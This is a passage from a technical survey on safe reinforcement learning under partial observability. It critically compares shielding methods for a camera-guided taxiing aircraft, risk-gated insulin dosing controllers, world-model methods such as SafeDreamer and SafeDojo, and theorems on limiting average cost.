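The first is local. The paper aims to show that each allowed action is acceptable with probability at least 1 − α, the coverage of the prediction sets, but leaves the proof to future work. An action is acceptable if some policy could then keep the risk over the next few steps at or below λ. This standard is optimistic because that policy sees the true position from then on, whereas the real aircraft still depends on its camera.

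The second statement is global, and the paper proves it, but only for an aircraft with perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The proof relies on each allowed action preserving at least a fraction 1 − λ of the remaining chance of staying safe. The possible losses compound over a long run. With λ = 0.01, the bound permits a 63% chance of failure over n = 100 steps. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit in the experiments, it permits a 96% chance over 30 steps.

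Here n is the length of the run, not the number of steps the shield looks ahead, and looking further ahead does not improve the bound. Suppose the aircraft can always choose between a harmless action and one that causes failure with probability λ. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the aircraft could choose the harmless one at every later step. An aircraft that always takes the risky action fails with exactly the probability in the formula. The shield in the previous section prevents this by giving the agent a budget for the whole run.

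The assumption that the aircraft never gets stuck is also strong. Even with perfect perception, a shield with a limited lookahead can lead an agent into a stuck state. If a crash is unavoidable but lies just beyond the lookahead, the shield allows the next step. After that step, the crash is within the lookahead and the shield allows no action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues show that an allowed action can make getting stuck almost certain. The δ-shield from the previous section avoids this problem because it never blocks the safest action, but it cannot limit total risk.

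### How the aircraft's choices undo the calibration

The 95% coverage of the prediction sets depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. This assumption is why, in the ranking argument above, the new image had an equal chance of taking each of the 826 places.

An agent can break this assumption just by moving differently. Suppose 90% of the calibration images show the aircraft near the centreline, where the prediction sets miss the true position 2% of the time. The other 10% show it near the edge, where the sets miss 32% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, as intended. If the aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, perhaps because a crosswind pushes it there or its controller steers badly, the miss rate rises to 17%, even though the network, the camera and the light are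 unchanged.

The shield makes this harder to avoid because it influences where the aircraft goes. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random spots on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft visits those spots in different proportions. They propose running the shielded aircraft, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating. They also leave open whether this process converges, since each recalibration changes the shield and therefore where the aircraft goes.

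Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this kind of change from what they call deployment shift, in which the misreading rates at a given position change, for example because it starts to rain. In the example above, the rates of 2% and 32% stayed the same and only the mixture changed. Recording a separate rate for each position therefore protects a designer against changes in the mixture.

This protection is not quite complete when each "position" is a range of distances and angles. A policy can change where in that range the aircraft tends to be, and the network may be less accurate at one end than at the other.

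### Ranges for the misreading rates

Scarbro and Mangal's method, interval POMDP shielding, starts from these separate rates. An interval POMDP is a POMDP in which some probabilities are known only as ranges. The method uses ranges for the observation probabilities and treats the transition probabilities as exactly known.

For each true position and each reading, a program counts how often the network gave that reading and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, as in the previous section for transitions. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 readings, which gives 256 intervals. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among them, as before, gives each a chance of error of about 0.0002.

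With ranges in place of exact rates, Bayes' rule gives a set of possible beliefs. The paper illustrates this with two states, which could be "left of the centreline" and "right of it". Suppose the probability that the aircraft is on the left is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "left" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the aircraft is on the left, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is on the right. After one report of "left", and if the aircraft has not moved, the new probability is lowest when every unknown takes its least favourable value:

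0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The most favourable values give 0.87. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73, as in the door example in the first section.

The shield scores an action by adding up the belief in all the states where an aircraft with perfect perception could safely take it. It uses whichever belief in the set gives the lowest total, and allows the action if that total is at least a threshold θ. If turning right is safe only on the left side, its score is 0.54, so a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield with the single belief of 0.73 would allow it.

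The threshold θ controls how much the probabilities count. At θ = 1, the shield would block any action that is unsafe in any state the aircraft might be in, much as a support-based shield does. At lower thresholds, it can allow actions that are unsafe only in very unlikely states.

### Tracking the set with linear programs

The exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to store. Each update can multiply the number of its corners, and the set can also become non-convex, which makes it harder to describe. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. The region inside these limits contains every belief the aircraft could have, along with some it could not.

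They update the limits using linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a sum whose unknowns satisfy linear inequalities. The aircraft's movement is already linear in the belief, but two parts of Bayes' rule are not.

The first is a product of two unknowns, the probability y of being in a state and the probability w of the reading in that state. If y is at least L and w is at least m, then (y − L)(w − m) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

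yw ≥ m·y + L·w − L·m

The right-hand side is linear. Three similar inequalities use the upper limits. The program replaces the product with a new unknown that must satisfy all four, which allows every true value of the product and some false ones. The program also removes the division that makes the probabilities add up to one, by rescaling all the unknowns so that the denominator becomes a constant.

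Each state needs one linear program for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, so TaxiNet needs 32 for every new image, plus some smaller ones that prepare the inequalities. Each step can only make the region too large, so the lowest score in the region is never higher than the true lowest score. The shield may therefore block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows one that the exact set would rule out.

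Scarbro and Mangal estimated the effect of this caution by comparing the region with a sample of beliefs that could really occur. On TaxiNet, the lowest score in the region was on average about 0.05 below the lowest in the sample. This is an upper bound on the true gap, since the sample may have missed the worst belief. A gap of 0.05 still matters when the threshold is 0.9 or 0.95.

### What the interval guarantee covers

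The resulting guarantee requires all the intervals to contain the true values, which they do with a chosen confidence over the test data. If they do, and the aircraft starts in a safe state, it stays safe for H steps with probability at least (θ·g)ᴴ, where g is the probability that an action allowed under perfect perception keeps a safe aircraft safe.

In all four of the paper's test problems, g is 1, so the bound is θᴴ and any failure of an aircraft that starts safely comes from perception. With a threshold θ of 0.95 and 20 steps, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe is 0.36, so the chance of failure could be as high as 64%. A designer who wants 95% safety over 20 steps would need a threshold of about 0.997, but the highest in the experiments was 0.95.

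This bound applies to an agent that depends on its camera, unlike the bound for perfect perception, and it does not require whole runs to be exchangeable with the calibration data. It still assumes that the misreading rates during operation lie within the ranges. The ranges allow for the limited number of test images, but they do not cover rain if all the images show dry weather.

The model also draws a new reading at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current position. Real errors can persist, since low sun or a worn centreline could cause the same misreading in one image after another. A misreading that occurs in 3% of images on average can occur in nearly every image for ten seconds. A shield that treats these readings as independent evidence would assign more and more probability to the wrong position.

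### Results on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields on TaxiNet, CartPole, Obstacle and Refuel. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced. Obstacle and Refuel are versions of the grid problems from earlier sections, with made-up ranges for the sensor errors. In every problem, a DQN controller proposed each action based on its last ten observations and actions. If the shield blocked the action, a randomly chosen allowed action replaced it. If the shield allowed no action, the run counted as stuck.

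Two of the five shields use intervals. One is the sound shield described above. The other is a sampled variant that takes less computation. It tracks up to 500 individual beliefs and tries 100 combinations of misreading rates at each update. It has no soundness guarantee, because it may miss the worst belief and allow an action that the sound shield would block. The third shield tracks a single belief based on the estimated rates, the fourth uses only the latest observation, and the fifth is support-based.

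In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of runs that failed and the second is the percentage that got stuck. The rest finished safely. Each figure comes from 200 runs at the threshold that gave that shield the fewest failures.

| | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 50 | 82 | 344 |
| Possible observations | 16 | 3 | 82 | 29 |
| Steps per run | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
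| Intervals, sound | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | infeasible | infeasible |
| Intervals, sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | infeasible |

On CartPole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly mattered. On Obstacle, where 50 states share three observations, the support-based shield stopped almost every run, while the shields that used probabilities and history let some runs finish.

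On TaxiNet, the sound interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs, compared with 35.5% for the single-belief shield. This advantage is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and the researchers picked the best of nine thresholds for each shield after seeing the results. In a separate test, they tried wider and narrower ranges for the misreadings. At its best setting in that test, the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% of runs and got stuck in 0.5%, while the sound shield failed in 27% and got stuck in 19.5%.

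The simpler shields do better when thresholds are chosen to finish as many runs as possible. The single-belief shield safely completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the sound interval shield. On Refuel, the shield that looks only at the latest observation completed 97% of runs and never got stuck. The controller, which has a memory, was probably the main reason for that result. None of the five methods ran the controller without a shield, so the comparison does not show how often the controller would have failed by itself.

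The support-based shield has no winning support on TaxiNet, so it should stop every run before the first action, yet some runs fail. This may be because runs start in a random state, which is sometimes the failure state. That would happen in about 6% of runs on TaxiNet, 2% on Obstacle and 1.2% on CartPole, roughly in line with the failure rates of 9%, 1% and 1.5%. If so, every shield's failure rate on TaxiNet includes about six percentage points that no shield could have prevented.

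The runs in the table used random misreading rates within their ranges. The researchers also searched those ranges for the rates that would cause the most failures. On TaxiNet, the sampled shield's failure rate then rose from 26.5% to 34.5%, close to the single-belief shield's 37.5%. The sound shield's rate rose only to 27%, although it got stuck more often. This is what one would expect if sampling misses the worst beliefs. But the search was small, with only five runs per candidate, and on Obstacle the single-belief shield failed less often under the rates the search found than under random ones, so the true worst case could be considerably worse.

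### Run time

On a server processor, the single-belief shield took 9.4 microseconds per decision on TaxiNet, the sampled interval shield took 21 milliseconds, and the sound one took 83 milliseconds. Waiting 83 milliseconds may be acceptable for a slowly taxiing aircraft, but computation time grows quickly with the number of states. The sound shield also ran on Obstacle, though far more slowly than the simple shields, but it was impractical on CartPole, which has only 82 states.

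The sampled shield ran on all four problems and took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel. The single-belief and latest-observation shields took less than a millisecond per decision on every problem. The support-based shield also took less than a millisecond on the three problems where it could run, because it does its slow computation in advance.

### Prediction sets against belief ranges

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one on TaxiNet, using the misreadings from the 2025 simulation, so these figures do not match the table above. With 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, fewer than any interval or single-belief shield, but it got stuck in 85.5%. The sound interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The single-belief shield failed less often,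 in 47% of runs, and completed more runs, 38%.

The 75% is higher than the nominal coverage would suggest. In this model, the conformal shield should allow a fatal action only when a prediction set misses the true position. If each set missed independently 5% of the time, about 64% of 20-step runs would contain a miss, so the sets seem to have missed more than 5% of the time. The runs may have visited positions that were harder to read, as in the edge example, or the random misreading rates may have been worse than the network's own.

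A prediction set also discards information that a belief keeps. If one blurred image suggests that the aircraft is far to the left, but the previous ten put it on the centreline, a belief update gives the new reading little weight. The conformal shield can't do this because it has to treat each set by itself.

### Why the support-based shield failed on Refuel

The support-based shield was infeasible on Refuel for a different reason than on TaxiNet. Scarbro and Mangal's program listed the reachable supports one by one, and there were too many for it to finish. However, Junges and colleagues' SAT-based method had solved two versions of Refuel in seconds.

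The two earlier versions of the model have 270 and 302 states and the newer one has 344, so the number of states alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of algorithm probably explains much of it, because checking all supports was already difficult on the earlier versions.

The newer version of Refuel is also harder because the agent observes less. A trained controller could solve the original almost perfectly, which left a shield little to improve, so Scarbro and Mangal hid from the agent whether it had crashed and whether it had any fuel left. Each observation now matches an average of 12 states, instead of 8 or 9.

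Because the sensor makes errors, a modeller using the SAT-based method would also have to make the sensor reading part of the state, which could turn 344 states into as many as 344 × 29 = 9,976. The method has solved the larger Avoid problem, which has even more states, but that problem also has 8,584 observations, so few of its states share an observation. In the converted Refuel model, up to 344 states could share one observation.

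Nobody has reported running the SAT-based method on the newer version of Refuel, so the experiment shows only that listing the supports explicitly is infeasible there. A better algorithm might find a usable shield for Refuel, but not for TaxiNet, where the program finished and found that no winning support exists.

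## Deep reinforcement learning that limits risk without ruling it out

The aircraft shields in the previous section need a list of positions and a table of misreadings, and the sound one was impractical for a model with 82 states. For many tasks, nobody can write such a model. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, its camera delivers thousands of pixel values at every step, and its engineers do not know exactly how the objects it touches will move. Deep reinforcement learning can still train an agent here, because a neural network accepts raw numbers and needs no list of transitions. Researchers have added several safety mechanisms to this training that make accidents less frequent but do not prove that a given action is safe.

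### Limits on average cost

A fixed penalty for accidents is hard to set when nobody knows how likely they are, so constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty during training. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and sets a limit d on the expected total. In the most common version, the agent maximises

reward − λ · cost

where the number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below.

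A limit on expected cost allows catastrophes in individual runs. At the junction where the light is red 99 times in 100, suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01. An agent that always goes left meets this limit, although it crashes whenever the light is blue. If the limit is 0.005, the best policy takes the detour in half of its runs to see the light, and goes left without seeing it in the other half.

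The average also does not show how the cost is distributed across episodes. Suppose an agent touches nothing in 39 of 40 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in contact with an obstacle. Its average cost is 25, a common limit in this field.

### Predicting the risk of each action

A penalty shapes training but does not check the agent's choices afterwards. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted risk at both stages. Its main test is automated insulin dosing for people with diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses a dose. It cannot observe how much of the last meal the body has yet to absorb.

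Computing a belief would require a model of the patient's body, so the controller instead uses a proxy state, a short summary of recent history. For glucose, the summary contains the current reading, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of how much insulin is still active. By default, it covers eight steps, or 24 minutes.

Each decision takes four steps:

1. For every possible action a in proxy state o, a learned predictor estimates the risk ρ(o, a), a number between 0 and 1, that the action will soon cause a violation.
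2. Five estimators, called critics, each predict the action's long-term reward. The highest prediction is Q⁺ and the lowest is Q⁻.
3. The controller combines the two as Q(o, a) = (1 − ρ) · Q⁺ + ρ · Q⁻.
4. It discards every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold, 0.25 for glucose, and takes the remaining action with the highest Q. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

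Suppose the critics' estimates range from 5 to 6 for a small dose and from 2 to 7 for a large dose. At a risk of 0.05, the small dose has a combined value of 5.95. At a risk of 0.10, the large dose has a combined value of 6.5, so the controller chooses it. If the large dose's risk rises to 0.24, its combined value falls to 5.8 and the controller switches to the small dose. At a risk of 0.30, the threshold rules out the large dose.

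Every action that passes the threshold has a risk of at most 0.25, so the pessimistic estimate gets at most a quarter of the weight in the combined value, which limits how cautious that value can be. Most of the protection against dangerous actions therefore has to come from the threshold itself and from a penalty on predicted risk used to train the critics.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true risk of the chosen action exceeds the threshold by at most a small error. The proof assumes that the predictor becomes accurate for every history and action as data accumulate. This assumption fails at the junction if the light is no longer in the window, because the predictor then cannot learn which direction is safe from any amount of data.

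The proof also assumes that there is always an action whose risk is below the threshold. In the last 48 hours of a glucose test, the predicted risk was above the threshold in 48% of steps. Under the method's rules, this should happen only when every action is above the threshold, so the controller was probably using its fallback about half the time.

In the same check, the predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with the risk calculated from the actual glucose response. But this calculation covers only one step ahead, and insulin acts with a delay, so a dose that causes low blood sugar an hour later could still have a low risk score. A threshold for each decision also does not limit the total risk, which can add up over the controller's 480 decisions a day.

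### Glucose control and navigation

Liu and colleagues trained the controller for one simulated month on each virtual patient and tested it for the next 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time with glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, below it and above it, averaged over ten virtual patients. PID is a standard controller that does not learn, Safe-PPO is a version of PPO with added safety measures, and the belief planner maintains a belief and plans ahead with it.

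| Controller | Adults, in range | Adults, low | Adults, high | Adolescents, in range | Adolescents, low | Adolescents, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |

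Risk gating kept glucose in range longest in both groups and took about a tenth of the belief planner's computing time. But it was not the best at preventing low blood sugar, the more immediate danger. Adults' glucose was too low 4.2% of the time, or about an hour a day, nearly twice as much as with ordinary PPO. Adolescents' glucose was too low for 2.7 hours a day. The differences between methods in time in range are also small compared with the variation between patients, which had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for adults with risk gating and 19 with PID.

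Hand-written rules stop the controller's insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling, and a rule-based teacher chooses the doses early in training. The paper varies the window, the threshold, the number of critics and the risk penalty, but does not test the controller without these rules, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from risk gating.

The second test was Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot earns reward for its task and incurs cost for unsafe behaviour. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. CPO and PCPO try to keep the policy within the cost limit at each update.

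| Method | Goal task, reward | Goal task, cost | Circle task, reward | Circle task, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.4 | 109.9 | 25.2 | 278.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 8.1 | 90.3 | 23.1 | 264.6 |
| CPO | −0.1 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 61.3 |
| PCPO | −0.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 51.7 |
| Belief planner | −0.7 | 101.5 | 9.5 | 237.2 |
| Risk gating | 5.4 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 106.5 |

Compared with PPO, risk gating reduced the cost by about two thirds and the reward by about half. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it earned the most reward per unit of cost, but this ratio does not show whether an agent is safe enough. They scale costs by a limit of 25, which risk gating exceeded by almost half on the first task and more than fourfold on the second. Only PCPO stayed below the limit on the first task, and its reward was negative. No method stayed below it on the second.

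### Practising inside a learned world model

An agent that learns from accidents must experience some, as the unshielded agents did in earlier experiments. With a world model, many of these accidents can be simulated. A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what will follow an action, including the reward and cost. The agent practises on the predicted sequences, so it needs fewer real steps.

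*SafeDreamer* (2023) combined a world model with a Lagrange multiplier and reported being the first algorithm to reach nearly zero cost in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a successor to Safety Gym, using only camera images. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) later included SafeDreamer in a comparison that used position and distance readings instead of images. It found that SafeDreamer's low cost came with a large loss of reward, and that SafeDreamer learned nothing on some tasks with more complex robots.

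*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended SafeDreamer with information available only during training. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image from its own camera. The simulator also provides the hazards' locations and the robot's speed, and a second world model learns from these data. Training pushes the image-based model's internal summary towards one that includes the extra data. The critics also use the extra data to evaluate the agent's actions. After training, the agent uses only the images.

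The paper's supporting theorem establishes the upper limit described in the section on verified controllers, which is the best value for an agent that sees the state. An agent with only a camera may be unable to reach that value, so the case for the design rests on the experiments. On three tasks with walking robots, the extra information raised the average reward from 4.5 with SafeDreamer to 10.7, but it did not improve safety, as the average cost went from 4.2 to 4.6.

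Huang and colleagues set a cost limit of 2 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They compare PIGDreamer with other methods twice and report different figures for it in each comparison.

| Task | Reward, first comparison | Cost, first comparison | Reward, second comparison | Cost, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PointPush1 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
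| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

The agent exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks in the first comparison, but met it or came within 0.01 of it in the second. The paper does not explain the difference. Even the agent's higher costs are well below those of the four methods without a world model in the first comparison, whose costs averaged between 25 and 39 with a limit of 25.

One of those four, PPO-Lag, had an average cost of 26.6. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it had costs of 90 and 265. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that their versions of the rival methods were poorly tuned or not fully trained, which would make risk gating look better than it is.

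*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The world model generates video of the predicted results of the arm's next movements. One network estimates from the frames whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the probability of touching an obstacle. For each group of tasks, these networks learned from 1,500 simulated runs, half of which contained collisions.

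In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target, the arm completed its task in 64.5% of runs and did so without a collision in 53.3%. The best competing method reached 45%. With obstacles farther away but in the arm's path, a layout absent from training, the lead over the best competing method shrank to 0.1 percentage points. On real robots, the arm succeeded without a collision in 70% of a small number of trials.

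During training, SafeDojo limits the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in each imagined run to 0.20. By the end of training, this average was 0.10. According to the paper, this does not establish that the robot meets the original cost limit in deployment, and the world model's errors can accumulate over a long imagined run.

### Theorems about average cost

Some learning methods guarantee a limit on expected cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one that handles continuous states and unknown dynamics. It starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit, and lets the agent depart from that policy when the limit leaves room. Before each action, a program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and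 the cost so far is 6. If the estimate is 3, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are never too low. Someone must also supply a cautious policy, for example from a simulator or past data.

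Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, drop the requirement that the agent sees the state. Their algorithm treats a window with the last l actions and l + 1 observations as if it were the state. It then alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, K times in all. This produces K policies, and the theorem bounds their average loss of reward and their average violation of the cost limit d. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

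loss ≤ δ(l) + (e + [d − d′ + δ(l)]₊) / ξ + √(log A) / (ξ√K)

violation ≤ [d′ − d + δ(l)]₊ + e + √(log A) / √K

Here d′ is the limit used in training, e is the error in estimating the value of a policy, and A is the number of actions. The margin ξ is the amount by which some policy can stay below the training limit, and [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The cost of forgetting everything before the window is

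δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. The number κ measures how quickly the past stops mattering. If two agents with different histories take the same action and receive the same observation, the difference between their beliefs must shrink by at least the factor 1 − κ.

A longer window therefore reduces the error exponentially. Setting d′ to d − δ(l) removes the first term of the violation bound but lowers the reward somewhat. However, the number of possible windows also grows exponentially with l. With five observations and four actions, there are 800,000 windows for l = 4 and 20 times as many for each further step. If κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, δ(4) is 12.5, which exceeds the maximum possible discounted cost of 10. Getting δ below 0.01 requires l = 15, which gives about 10²⁰ possible windows.

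The assumption about κ also excludes tasks in which an early observation stays important. An agent that saw red and one that saw blue are certain of different states when they reach the junction. Both receive the same observation on the way there, and their beliefs stay just as far apart, so no positive κ exists.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over the K policies. If half of them have no cost and the other half have twice the permitted cost, the average violation is zero. A designer can make the guarantee apply to the expected cost of a run by picking one of the K policies at random each time, but the theorem does not cover the last policy by itself or safety during training.

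Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent crosses from the left side to a goal on the right, earning a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and incurring a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. With probability 0.3, a random move replaces the one it chose. The agent observes only "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal", and with probability 0.1 a random one of these replaces the correct observation. The discounted cost limit was 0.692. In the main experiment, they calculated each policy's value exactly in the window model to separate the effect of the window from estimation errors. The table gives results in the real grid after 10,000 updates.

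| Window length l | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 |

A longer window improved reward and safety, as the theorem suggests. But even with the longest window, the cost was 34% above the limit. The researchers did not know κ, so they trained with the original limit instead of a stricter one. A planner with the exact model and a full belief earned a reward of 3.43 and stayed within the limit, so the task was feasible. An agent that could see its position earned 4.16.

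Discounting weakens the limit further. An agent that avoided the unsafe cells for 26 steps and then stayed in them forever would still meet the limit, because its discounted cost would be 0.9²⁶ / (1 − 0.9), or about 0.65.

### What clean test runs show

Without a proof, the evidence that an agent is safe comes from testing it. The first section's calculation for 299 clean runs works for any number N of independent runs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which

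(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N.

After 512 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 60 failures in 10,000 uses. A tester needs three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million. Huang and colleagues averaged their costs over ten evaluation episodes. An agent that touched nothing in all ten could still make contact in 26% of episodes over the long run. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/N approximation is less accurate for so few runs.

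The rule applies to an agent chosen before the test. Suppose a team trains 100 agents that each fail in 1% of runs, and tests each one on 512 runs. Any particular agent has a 0.6% chance of completing its test without a failure, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If the team picks that agent and reports its 512 clean runs, the 0.6% bound is wrong. Testing the chosen agent again on new runs solves this.

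The test runs also have to resemble real use. Liu and colleagues' virtual patients eat four meals a day at about the same times, so test runs without safety violations would be little evidence of safety for a patient who skips dinner.

A proof covers rare events that testing would almost certainly miss. If a model includes a gust of wind that blows the agent into a trap once in a billion steps, a reach-avoid shield blocks every action that exposes the agent to it. But the proof does not cover what the model leaves out. In the earlier example of a row of four cells, if the model omits the two-cell move, the shield allows the agent to go east twice and then south, and the agent crashes in 19% of runs. Twenty test runs would have a 98.5% chance of revealing the problem. Neither proof nor testing protects against an event that is both rare and missing from the model.

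### When there is no model to prove anything about

In the four-cell example, the modeller can add the missing move and compute the shield again. For a robot arm in an unfamiliar kitchen, nobody has a model to correct or to base a proof on. The designer must choose among learned safety mechanisms, hand-written rules and not using the robot.

A formal method with a poor model can also perform worse than a heuristic. One of the methods compared with SafeDojo was a filter based on control barrier functions, which provably keep a system inside a safe region if the geometry and camera calibration are accurate. With this filter, the arm completed its task without a collision in 28.5% of runs, compared with 39% for the same kind of policy without it. The filter raised the share of completed tasks that were free of collisions from 75% to 88%, but the arm completed far fewer tasks. In the glucose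 tests, the belief planner kept adolescents' glucose in range 57% of the time, compared with 72% for risk gating. An inaccurate model of the patients may be one reason, although the paper does not test this.

A designer can prove some properties of a controller without a model of its environment. For example, checking that a program always follows a simple rule, such as stopping insulin below a certain glucose reading, requires no model of the patient. The patient's glucose may still fall too low, because insulin from earlier doses keeps working after the controller stops.
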